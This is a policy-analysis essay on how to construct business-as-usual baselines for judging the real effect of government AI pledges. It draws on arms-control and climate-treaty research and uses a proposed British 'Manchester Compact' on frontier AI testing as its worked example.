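# Constructing a business-as-usual baseline for national frontier AI development and safety practice

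## What a business-as-usual baseline is and why AI pledges need one

A business-as-usual baseline is an estimate of what would have happened if a government or firm had not made a particular promise. Analysts of climate policy and arms control have used such estimates for decades, because knowing that a promise was kept is a poor guide to how much it changed. Governments now also make promises about artificial intelligence (AI), such as to attract investment, set up bodies that test new systems, or keep dangerous uses in check. When the promised result arrives, people can easily credit the promise, even if the result would have happened anyway.

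India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, shows the difficulty. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would receive over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. This was closer to a forecast than a promise, but governments get credit for both in much the same way. Nolan (2026) reported in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that Microsoft's plan to invest $50 billion across poorer countries by 2030 builds on $17.5 billion it had committed to India the year before, so the summit did not bring about that earlier commitment. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani announced $110 billion and $100 billion over longer periods, but they may have planned to build many of those data centres anyway. Even if the full $200 billion arrives by early 2028, the total alone will not show whether the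 summit brought in most of the money or none of it.

### Compliance and effect

A pledge is a public promise by a government or firm about what it will do or achieve. Whoever makes the pledge usually sets the target, and the pledge is usually not legally binding. Compliance means reaching the target. The additional effect is the difference between the outcome under the pledge and the baseline, so calculating it does not require the target.

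Write A for the actual level of whatever the pledge concerns and B for its baseline level. For a pledge to restrain something, such as pollution or the number of missiles:

additional effect = B − A

For a pledge to supply something, such as money, staff or safety tests:

additional effect = A − B

Either way, a positive number means that things moved in the promised direction.

Whether a government keeps a pledge does not show how much the pledge changed. Suppose a government promises that a new public institute will test ten AI models a year. If the institute tests ten but existing agencies would have tested ten anyway, the government has kept its promise without adding any tests. If the institute tests eight and the agencies would have tested only two, the government has broken its promise but added six tests. If the agencies would have tested fourteen and the reorganisation cut the number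 to eleven, the government has kept its promise but reduced testing by three.

The arithmetic is simple, but nobody can observe B. Any error in the estimate of B causes an error of the same size in the estimated effect, which matters most when the effect is small compared with the total. Suppose firms would have invested about $200 billion without a pledge, and the analyst's estimate of that figure could be wrong by 15 per cent, or $30 billion, either way. The analyst could not then distinguish a real effect of $20 billion from an error in the baseline.

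### The argument from treaties

The argument that compliance alone shows little comes from research on international agreements. By the mid-1990s, a group of political scientists and international lawyers had concluded that states mostly keep their treaties and that this takes very little enforcement. They thought governments should treat the remaining breaches as management problems and respond with technical help and better reporting, and they expected this approach to work for more ambitious agreements later. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) named this group the managerial school. They accepted most of its findings but rejected the conclusions it drew from them.

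They explain the mistake with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done any damage. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the wrong notes, finds few in either place, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has missed that an orchestra short of rehearsal time will choose easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Unless she adjusts for the difficulty of the pieces, her count of mistakes is no evidence about the effect of the cuts.

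States also choose which treaties to write from an unlimited range of possible ones, and they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break. Existing treaties therefore tend to be easy to keep. A high compliance rate may mean that states keep their word however hard that is, or only that they promised what Downs and colleagues call "little more than they would do in the absence of a treaty", and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

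To separate the two, an analyst needs a measure of difficulty. Downs and colleagues propose using the depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If an agreement restrains an activity to a target level T, its depth on paper is B − T. The depth that states achieve is B − A, which is the same as the additional effect. It equals the depth on paper only when the outcome exactly meets the target.

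Since B is unknown, they suggest two stand-ins, which they call crude. One is the level at the time of signing, and the other extends the yearly rate of change from before the signing. The choice matters a great deal when the quantity is growing. For example, a country might have 100 units of something, growing by 50 per cent a year, and promise to have no more than 150 in two years. The promise allows growth of 50 units from the level at signing, but it has a depth of 75 when measured against the earlier trend, which leads to 225. If growth was about to slow to 20 per cent a year for unrelated reasons, the country would have reached only 144 without the promise and would not need to change anything to keep it.

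Downs and colleagues then connect depth to enforcement, using a model of two states that agree to cut tariffs from 100 per cent. The deeper the cut, the more each state gains by cheating, and that gain rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. With their chosen numbers, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. States unwilling to punish each other will therefore settle for shallow agreements and keep them, which is the pattern the managerial school had observed.

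Their historical evidence is strongest for the arms treaties of the 1970s. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent, and the arms-control scholar Jozef Goldblat noted that its limits closely matched the programmes both sides had already planned. Their environmental case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Most of the emissions cuts came before states ratified it, and they cite the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the protocol formalised reductions that polluters were ready to make voluntarily.

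The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are the awkward cases for Downs and colleagues. One of these, START, cut the long-range missiles and bombers that it covered by about 30 per cent and their warheads by 40 per cent. These cuts are deep by either stand-in, but the treaty had no strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that there is "no easy answer" here. They doubt the baseline, because both stand-ins describe the conduct of a Soviet political system that had since ceased to exist. They remark that nobody would measure NATO's achievements by comparing Germany's behaviour during the war with its behaviour afterwards. The same objection applies to their own method, since a baseline drawn from the past is reliable only if the past would have continued.

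### What the managerial school had to say

Chayes and Chayes (1993) gave the fullest statement of the opposing view three years earlier, in *On Compliance*. They argue that states seldom break a treaty on purpose. More often, the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to do what it promised, or the change takes time. Four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half of its member states had fully met the requirement to report their consumption of the restricted chemicals. Most of those that had not reported were developing countries that could not gather the data without technical help. It would be a mistake to read their failure to report as bad faith, and threatening sanctions would not have produced the data.

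This is a good argument about why states fail to comply, but it doesn't address the claim that complying may take little effort. Two other points in the same article bear more directly on baselines. Chayes and Chayes hold that negotiation changes what states want. Governments review their positions at home for years, listen to scientists and to each other, and sometimes discover interests they did not know they had. The first intergovernmental meeting on ozone policy took place in 1977, a decade before the Protocol. If chemical firms cut production before ratification because they saw a treaty coming, those cuts were partly an effect of the treaty, and a baseline drawn in 1987 would wrongly count them as business as usual.

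Shallow agreements can also be a first step towards deeper ones. The ozone convention of 1985 contained no substantive obligations. Two years later the Montreal Protocol set a cut of 50 per cent from 1986 levels by 2000, and by 1990 the parties had agreed to a complete phase-out by the same date. A depth score of zero for the 1985 text would have been correct, but it would have given no indication of these later commitments.

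The two sides disagree about what makes states keep their word, but they are much closer on whether keeping it shows that anything changed. Chayes and Chayes mention the whaling convention, whose parties complied fully with their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. They still regard compliance as a fair first approximation to effectiveness. It probably is when states have bargained hard over a target and somebody had reason to push it beyond what the others would have done unprompted. The approximation is weakest when a government writes its own pledge, because nobody is pushing it to promise more. The managerial school also warns against the opposite error of assuming that a missed target means nothing changed. A government that misses its target may have lacked staff or money, and may still have moved a long way from its baseline.

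### The AI pledges in question

Many of these pledges concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and translate a contract. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* points out that people are still working out what else such models can do. Models acquire their abilities from data through training, and training compute is the total number of calculations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Governments and analysts use training compute as a rough sign of how capable a model is likely to be, because they can estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests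 advanced models or researches their risks, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

Governments have made their collective AI pledges at a series of summits. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, produced a declaration on AI safety. The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced another declaration and a set of voluntary safety commitments by companies. In Paris in February 2025, the emphasis moved to economic opportunity. About 60 countries signed the final statement, which a column in the Taipei Times (2025) called vague, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI. The United States and Britain did not sign, as Perlo's *After Paris* (2025) noted. In New Delhi a year later, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's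 *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The next summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported, so analysts can still construct a baseline in advance for any pledges governments make there.

Some of what AI pledges contain cannot be tested for effect. A declaration of principles names no specific action to compare with and without the pledge. Other items were complete before anyone signed. The *Statement at Paris Summit re inclusive AI* (2025) lists as one means of delivery a platform for public-interest AI that its founding members "have launched". Launching it may have been valuable, and the founders may have timed it for the summit, but a later report that the platform exists would not be evidence of what the statement achieved.

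Where the pledges are specific enough to check, people have tended to check compliance. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), cites a civil-society tracker of the companies' Seoul commitments. After the February 2025 deadline, it counted six firms in full compliance, four in partial compliance and six that had fallen short. This count is useful, but it doesn't show how much the pledges changed what firms did. Some of the six compliant firms might have done the same things without a pledge, and one of the six that fell short may have changed its practice more than any of them.

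### Copying the Paris climate agreement

The question matters more if governments follow the advice to model an AI agreement on the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol, set binding targets through collective negotiation, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris agreement, each state sets its own target and must submit stronger ones over time, but none is legally required to meet its target. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* credits this design with attracting more than 190 parties. It also reports the standard criticism that states can commit to very little and rely on the efforts of others. In the notation above, each state chooses its own T, and setting T equal to B requires the least effort.

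Downs and colleagues asked in 1996 whether agreements with many members must be shallow, and said they did not know.

In July 2026, Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, argued for an "AI Paris Agreement" in *What AI Governance Demands*. It would combine voluntary, regularly updated commitments with testing and verification borrowed from nuclear arms control. She proposes common definitions for frontier models, mandatory incident reporting, shared evaluation standards and independent tests of risky systems. She also wants mechanisms to assess the "credibility and impact" of each commitment, but does not describe how they would work. Verification would establish A, but assessing impact also requires B, which data centre inspections cannot establish. *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) also favours extending the Paris model to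 AI, provided that states phase the agreement in, make allowances for developing countries and provide technical assistance. Those conditions respond to the managerial school's worry about capacity but not to the worry about depth.

One limit of the comparison with climate is that every country emits greenhouse gases, so every country has something to restrain. Perlo observes that only a few nations control the development of the most advanced AI, and according to Nolan, roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure is under American and Chinese control. For most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, the baseline level of frontier training is close to zero. If one of these countries promised to restrain frontier training, the promise would be kept but would have no additional effect. Its pledges to supply something, such as staff for a safety institute,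 could still have a measurable effect.

### Two complications

In countries that build frontier models, private firms make most of the decisions that a baseline has to predict. Chayes and Chayes describe the same problem in a treaty to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent. The treaty binds states, but the sulphur comes from power stations and cars, so states must act through a long chain of laws, regulations and inspections that may or may not work. AI pledges are similar, except that states often have fewer laws to act through. Companies announced the largest sums at New Delhi, so a baseline for Indian AI investment is mostly a forecast of what Reliance, Adani, Microsoft and their competitors would have spent anyway, plus a smaller amount for state spending.

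The other complication is that AI spending and the compute behind it have grown fast and irregularly, and the two stand-ins of Downs and colleagues differ most when growth is like this. In the example of the country with 100 units, the verdict on the promise depended entirely on whether growth would have continued at 50 per cent or slowed to 20. An analyst of AI has to make the same kind of guess for nearly every quantity that governments make pledges about.

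## Choosing what the counterfactual holds fixed

A government that had not made its pledge might have done nothing more, renewed its old programmes, or gone ahead with everything it was already preparing. Each of these imagined alternatives, which analysts call counterfactuals, gives a different baseline and so a different estimate of the pledge's effect.

A pledge that Britain is preparing shows how much the choice matters. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's large economies, in 2027, and on 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed using it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts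 should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should have reason to trust that AI does more good than harm. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by the MP who questioned him, records Burnham suggesting that the independent experts might work inside the companies. The Compact is still a proposal, so an analyst can write down a baseline before the pledge exists.

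### Four versions of "without the pledge"

The narrowest counterfactual allows no new policy after the freeze date, the cutoff for including new plans and policies in the baseline. Laws stay in force, but a programme whose money runs out in 2028 ends then, because renewing it would take a new decision. A broader version assumes that existing policies continue, so ministers renew that programme at its present size. The analyst can then add adopted policies that have not yet taken effect, such as a budget that the government has approved but not begun to spend. The broadest version also includes announced intentions, such as draft bills and published strategies, but it has to leave out the pledge under study. Otherwise the baseline would already contain the pledge's effect, and the analyst would find no effect.

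Climate officials drew similar distinctions first. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules, published by the UNFCCC (the UN's climate convention), call for states to project their emissions "with measures", counting policies they have implemented or adopted. States may add a projection "with additional measures", which also counts planned policies, and one "without measures", which leaves out every policy after a chosen starting year. If that year is the freeze date, "without measures" is the same as no new policy. If it is much earlier, comparing against this projection gives the effect of all policy since then, which is far more than can be attributed to one pledge.

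The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, divides policies differently in its *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026). Its Current Policies Scenario includes only what was firmly in place by August 2026. Its Stated Policies Scenario adds concrete proposals and official strategy documents, but does not assume that governments reach aspirational goals. *The return of realism in global oil forecasts*, by NCEA, a think tank critical of the agency, points out that in the IEA's 2025 outlook oil demand peaks under stated policies but not under current ones, even by 2050. NCEA regards the Current Policies Scenario as the realistic one. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, objects that this scenario amounts to assuming that governments everywhere abandon their plans. Which scenario is more realistic depends on how often governments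 carry out what they announce, and an analyst building an AI baseline has to make the same judgement.

The energy scenarios also show why a baseline needs an explicit rule for policies that expire. Japan's efficiency standard for new cars aims at about 4 litres per 100 kilometres in 2030. The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) holds cars at that level afterwards in the current policies scenario, but lets them improve to about 3 litres by 2050 in the stated policies scenario. Unlike an efficiency standard, a public institute that tests AI models needs funding to continue, so the choice between assuming no new policy and assuming policies in force may determine whether the institute exists in the baseline at all.

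Policy should be the only thing that differs between the four versions. The IEA assumes slower technological change under current policies, so its scenarios differ partly because of technology. It also warns that "business as usual" can be a misleading label where new technologies are already spreading, because rapid change is normal there. According to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's summary, the *EMEP/EEA Guidebook*, a European manual on emissions, has a stricter rule and says all three official projections should use the same outside economic assumptions. For AI, this means using the same chip prices, company budgets and number of new models in every version.

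### Applying all four to the Manchester Compact

Suppose governments agree on the Compact in 2027, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests 26 frontier models in 2029. The test numbers are invented, but the policies come from the Prime Minister's Office.

| Counterfactual | What the institute has to work with | Tests in the baseline | Additional effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | Its present money until that runs out | 4 | 22 |
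| Policies in force | Its present budget, renewed each year | 12 | 14 |
| Adopted policies | The same, plus a share of £500 million from the latest Budget | 20 | 6 |
| Announced intentions | The same, plus an offer to evaluate companies' models | 24 | 2 |

An analyst could therefore use the same 26 tests to claim that the Compact added 22 tests or only two. Some of the classifications are also debatable. The £500 million covers AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier testing, so the analyst must find out how much of it the institute will get. The offer to evaluate companies' models came in the same statement as the Compact. If it is part of the pledge, it does not belong in the baseline, and the effect in the bottom row rises from two tests to six.

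The guardrail on reporting incidents raises a similar problem. The government says it will pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would cover data centres and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Until it passes, the bill is an announced intention. An analyst who includes only adopted policies would leave it out of the baseline, and might later credit the Compact with reports that the bill would have produced anyway.

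For most AI pledges, the best central baseline includes adopted policies, and one that also includes announced intentions provides a harder test. Adopting a policy takes votes or money and leaves a dated record, whereas announcing one takes little effort, and governments tend to make many announcements around summits. A bill that a government with a secure majority has already introduced is an exception, because it will probably pass. The no-new-policy baseline is useful mainly for setting an upper limit on the effect of a pledge to supply something. It nearly always overstates that effect, because few governments let every programme lapse.

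### Firm, country or world

A pledge can move an activity from one place to another without creating more of it. Suppose a developer would have let an American agency test its next model, but because of the Compact it lets the British institute test the model instead. Britain gains a test and the United States loses one, so the world total stays the same. Data centres raise the same problem on a larger scale, since a company that builds in one country may cancel a project in another.

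The baseline should have the same scope as the claim people make for the pledge. If a government promises to bring data centres to its own country, it can fairly count one that would otherwise have gone to a neighbour. Burnham claims that nations can keep AI under human control, which concerns the whole world. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before announcing the Compact and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so a baseline for Britain alone would miss much of what he wants to change. Baselines for individual firms are also useful, because a world total can stay level while one developer starts testing and another stops.

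For a joint agreement, the analyst must also decide what other states do in the baseline. Suppose that two countries each pledge to test the same ten models, which nobody would test otherwise. If the baseline contains neither pledge, the agreement adds tests of ten models. If each country's baseline assumes that the other keeps its pledge, each pledge adds none, because the other country would test all ten anyway. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the effect of the whole agreement, while the second measures the effect of one country's pledge when the other's is already in place.

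For the Manchester Compact, it makes more sense to remove every signatory's pledge together, because nobody yet knows who will sign. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on a Politico story, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable. The baseline should keep policies that other states already have, as well as the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which is dated 2 September and opens with what AI could do for industry and productivity. If governments act on that text, those actions should not count as effects of the Manchester Compact.

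### Freeze dates and anticipation

The IEA used August 2026 as the cut-off for an outlook it published in November. AI pledges seldom follow such a regular calendar, and the Compact has at least three defensible freeze dates. The first is 22 September 2026, when *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Britain would try to broker a global agreement. The second is 30 November, when Burnham named the Compact and described its contents. The third is the day in 2027 when governments agree a text, if they do.

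Waiting to set the baseline has a drawback, because firms and ministries act early when they expect a pledge. A developer might start reporting incidents before the rules arrive, hoping to influence those rules, and a ministry might hire staff to be ready. This is called anticipation. Chayes and Chayes described it when they argued that negotiations change behaviour before anyone signs.

For example, suppose an institute has 200 staff in September 2026 and would grow by five people a month without the Compact. Because ministers expect the Compact, it grows by ten a month instead. It has 320 staff when governments agree the text a year later, and 440 a year after that. Without the Compact it would have had 320 by then, so the true effect is 120 people. An analyst who sets the freeze date at the signing and extends the previous year's growth will project 440 staff and find no effect.

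An early freeze date causes the opposite error, because the baseline leaves out later changes unrelated to the pledge. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, he ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. The attacks gave ministers a reason to spend more on AI security with or without a Compact. An analyst who froze the baseline in September would credit the Compact with all of that spending.

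Anticipation can delay action as well as bring it forward. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. If Burnham had not planned a Compact, a British law might have come sooner. The right baseline might then include a law that Britain does not yet have, and the Compact's effect on British oversight could be negative for a year or two.

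A sensible compromise is to freeze the baseline at the first credible public sign of the pledge, here 22 September, and then review each later policy. If dated documents give an unrelated reason for a policy, such as a cyber-attack, it goes back into the baseline. If a ministry justified new testing posts by pointing to the Compact, the posts stay out. Whether the £500 million belongs in the baseline depends on when and why the Treasury decided to spend it. Where the documents are inconclusive, the analyst can calculate the effect with and without the policy in the baseline and publish the range. This method will still miss some anticipation, because insiders learn of a pledge before the public does. Burnham, for example, discussed AI risks with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before he set out the guardrails in public.

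### Fixed and updated baselines

A fixed baseline keeps the analyst's original numbers, while an updated one changes when outside conditions turn out differently than expected. *Projections of Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Removals* (Wartmann, Sheldon and Watterson, 2021), a guide for climate officials, recommends updating projections as knowledge and assumptions change. Pakistan's climate plan shows the risk of not updating them. In 2021 Pakistan put its business-as-usual emissions for 2030 at 1,603 million tonnes, 227 per cent above the 2018 level. That projection appears unchanged from 2016, according to Climate Analytics' *Data references for analysis based on the IPCC 6th Assessment Report*.

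Updating the baseline can also mislead. Suppose the British institute would test half of all new frontier models without the Compact. The analyst expects developers to release 20 models, so the baseline is ten tests. Developers release 40, and the institute tests 18. That is eight more tests than the fixed baseline, but two fewer than an updated baseline of 20 tests. The updated figure is fairer if the Compact had no influence on the number of releases. But if developers would have released 60 models and the Compact persuaded them to hold back 20, the updated baseline should be 30 tests, and basing it on 40 releases would leave out the Compact's effect on releases.

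The safest approach is to fix the formula in advance and update only the inputs that the pledge cannot plausibly affect. Under a related safeguard in the UNFCCC rules, a state may use a projection to assess progress towards its target only if it has identified that projection as its baseline. This prevents a government from later choosing the most convenient of several forecasts. A trend break (a lasting change in a growth rate) needs stricter rules than an ordinary update.

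### When governments write their own baseline

A government can make a pledge look more ambitious without changing the target by choosing a different baseline B. It gains by overstating what would have happened anyway if it promises to restrain something, and by understating it if it promises to supply something, as many AI pledges do. For example, a minister who wants credit for a testing programme might claim that no testing would have happened without it.

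National climate pledges provide the best-documented cases, because many states set their targets against forecasts they wrote themselves. *Self-preservation strategy for approaching global warming targets in the post-Paris Agreement era* found that more than 70 per cent of the parties that had ratified the Paris Agreement measured their cuts against business as usual. Only 48 explained how they calculated it, and none gave the source of its data. The practice is especially common outside the G20, where *Updated nationally determined contributions collectively raise ambition levels but need strengthening further* counted about 60 such pledges among 99 countries.

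Türkiye is the clearest example. In November 2025 it promised to limit its emissions to 643 million tonnes in 2035, and described this as a cut of 466 million tonnes from a business-as-usual level of 1,109 million. Its emissions in 2023 were 483 million tonnes. They would have to grow by about 7 per cent a year to reach the business-as-usual level, compared with about 2.6 per cent a year between 2010 and 2023.

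Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC Target* (2026), an independent assessment, projected that Türkiye's existing policies would lead to emissions of 551 to 641 million tonnes in 2035, excluding forests and other land use. The target, counted the same way, is 694 million tonnes, which is 53 to 143 million more than under existing policies. The pledge is 466 million tonnes below the government's baseline but above the independent one. The Center for Global Sustainability's *2035 NDC Assessment* (2026) also concluded that the target permits a large rise in emissions, of 31 to 33 per cent from 2023.

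A model built for other purposes had already raised doubts about Turkish emissions forecasts. *A unified modelling framework for projecting sectoral greenhouse gas emissions* (Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, 2024) used one method to project business-as-usual emissions for many countries. According to FinChannel, the official projections of Indonesia, Iran and Turkey exceeded the model's by as much as 50 per cent or more, and Crespo Cuaresma thought these countries were probably overstating their emissions. The model could be wrong about Turkey, but three separate assessments found the country's forecasts too high, which makes the finding harder to dismiss.

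A high baseline is not always inflated. Soezer, Rentería and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Crediting Space*, point out that business-as-usual figures are more than double 2022 emissions for Cambodia and about triple for Burundi. But Cambodia's figure is for 2035 and requires emissions to grow by only about 6 per cent a year, which might happen in a fast-growing developing economy. Burundi's requires about 15 per cent a year to 2030, which is much harder to defend. Soezer and colleagues add that countries can sell some of their emissions cuts abroad, and a high baseline makes them appear to have more to sell.

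### Which remedies work

Having outsiders write the baseline removes the government's temptation to make its pledge look good, but outsiders make mistakes and know less about a ministry's unpublished plans. Climate Action Tracker's range for Türkiye spans 90 million tonnes, and the group has since revised its projections. Governments can also put pressure on outsiders. The IEA dropped its Current Policies Scenario in 2020 and revived it in 2025 after pressure from the Trump administration, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA*. The agency said it brought the scenario back because the pandemic and the energy crisis had passed. For the Manchester Compact, the AI Security Institute probably knows most about British testing, but it belongs to the government and is preparing standards for the G20 to discuss. It would do better to supply the data and let a university or an audit office write the baseline.

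Publishing the baseline before the pledge prevents a government from later adjusting the baseline to suit the pledge. Türkiye published both in the same document. Early publication helps less when the government writes the baseline itself and already knows what it will pledge, because it can inflate the baseline in advance.

If the assumptions are public, other people can redo the calculation. Under the UNFCCC rules, states "should" describe their models, their economic assumptions and how sensitive the results are, which leaves them room not to. Türkiye disclosed only that it had used its 2018 emissions inventory, and promised to give the method in a later report. Ghana pledged 64 million tonnes of cuts between 2021 and 2030 "without reference to either a static or dynamic baseline", as Soezer and colleagues report. An AI pledge to carry out "100 additional tests" would have the same flaw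 as Ghana's if it didn't specify what the tests were additional to.

Disclosure is probably the most useful single measure, since it can expose a bad baseline no matter who wrote it. It works better when the baseline is published early, because readers can then check the assumptions before anyone knows whether they suit the result.

A registered baseline for the Manchester Compact could be quite short. It could cover the guardrail on independent checks by forecasting how many developers will let outside experts test their models before release, and the guardrail on openness by forecasting how many serious incidents developers will report and how quickly. Public trust in AI is much harder to connect to any one agreement and might be better left out. The document would list existing policies by date and status, including the £500 million and the cyber security bill, and state the formula, the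 outside inputs and the freeze date. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Developers may start to adjust as soon as they read the details, so the best time to register the baseline is before the institute publishes them.

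## Separating what governments control from what firms decide

A baseline for the Manchester Compact has to forecast how many developers will let outside experts test their models. Britain can offer and pay for these tests, but private companies own the models and can refuse. Before estimating what would have happened anyway, an analyst needs to work out how much of the outcome the government could have changed.

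### Promising a step or an outcome

International lawyers distinguish an obligation of conduct, which requires a state to take certain steps, from an obligation of result, which requires a certain outcome. Suppose Britain promises to employ 50 model testers and offer their services to every frontier developer. This is an obligation of conduct, and Britain meets it even if every developer declines. A promise that no company will release an untested frontier model in Britain in 2029 is an obligation of result, and a single untested release would breach it.

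The two promises need different baselines. The analyst uses budgets and staffing plans to estimate how many testers Britain would have employed anyway. For the releases, the analyst has to predict what several companies would have done, which is much harder.

Governments can achieve some results without any company's help. For example, a promise to publish a national plan for AI incidents by June 2028 is a promise of result, and ministers can keep it themselves. The legal distinction between promises of conduct and promises of result therefore helps an analyst decide what to count, but it does not establish whether governments or firms control the outcome.

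### How international law treats private emitters

Climate law has the same problem, because private companies produce most emissions. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Foster observes in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that private actors are not central to the opinion, but that the judges clearly expect states to regulate them.

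The judges apply a standard of due diligence. According to the text published by the United Nations, a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent serious harm, but it does not have to succeed. It must pass rules, enforce them, supervise the operators and assess the risks. The effort required depends on the state's capabilities and on the danger, and for climate change the judges called the standard "stringent". They also cited another tribunal's view that due diligence is especially relevant where private actors carry out most of the activity.

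Under this standard, a state is responsible for failing to regulate a company's emissions, not for the emissions themselves. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) records that this failure can include not passing the laws needed to limit private emissions. A state can also be responsible for its own decisions that encourage emissions, and Slaughter and May's *ICJ advisory opinion on states' climate-related obligations* lists exploration licences and fossil fuel subsidies among them. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) says the opinion places no direct obligations on companies.

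The judges also considered targets that states set for themselves. The Paris Agreement requires states to submit a target, which is an obligation of result, and to take measures to meet it, which is an obligation of conduct. The judges held that each target must be more demanding than the last and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition", rejecting some governments' argument that they could put whatever they liked in their targets. This is a legal answer to the worry that a state will promise only its own baseline, though there is no agreed way to measure the highest possible ambition.

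None of this automatically applies to AI, because the ICJ was interpreting climate treaties and a long-standing duty to protect the environment, and no comparable treaty covers frontier models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes one that would require states to make developers submit to audits above a set amount of training compute. A network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

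Even without a treaty, an analyst can use due diligence to check which powers the government had, whether it used and enforced them, and whether it knew what its firms were doing. But due diligence measures effort, and a perfectly diligent government may still have no additional effect.

### What a state can make developers do

Governments have seven main levers over AI developers. The speeds below are rough estimates and assume the government already has the legal power to act, unless the entry mentions a new law.

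| Lever | What it can change | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and release rules | Whether and when a model comes out, and which tests come first | Days for an order, often years for a new law |
| Export controls | Who abroad can get chips or models | Days for access, years for a rival's capabilities |
| Procurement | The terms on which firms supply the government | Weeks to drop a supplier, months or years to change a product |
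| Public compute | Who outside the large firms can train and study models | Months to rent, years to build |
| Planning and power permits | Where and when firms build data centres | Months to years |
| Emergency production powers | Whose orders firms fill first, and what they must report | Days to weeks |
| Ownership | A company's strategy and choice of managers | Months to buy in, years to change course |

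Most of these levers are better at restricting frontier AI than at producing it. A government with a licensing law can quickly forbid a release, but it can't order a company to invent a better model. Other things being equal, a state therefore has more control over fulfilling a pledge to restrain frontier AI than a pledge to supply it.

Frontier developers should also be easier to supervise than most polluters because there are few of them. Belfield (2024) argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments could focus on five to ten companies, each able to make a frontier training run only once or twice a year. Belfield suggested first requiring companies to notify the government before a large run, then adding risk assessments, and eventually requiring approval both to train a model and to release it. A company that refused to comply would lose the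 right to gather large numbers of advanced chips.

The United States has moved only a short way toward requiring review of frontier models before release. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the White House briefly considered making developers submit their most capable models for review before release. The order it issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI safety institute, has testing agreements with five developers. Although the government was reluctant to compel testing, on 12 June it used an export control directive to cut off non-US citizens' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, almost at once.

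A government can set a frontier data centre back a year by withholding a permit, but granting one promptly only removes an obstacle. The company still has to want the site and pay for it. Building also takes longer than withholding a permit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site allows twelve months.

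Governments can impose rules quickly under emergency powers, but those rules may not last. In 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to order developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A baseline that assumed the reports would continue would have been wrong within fifteen months.

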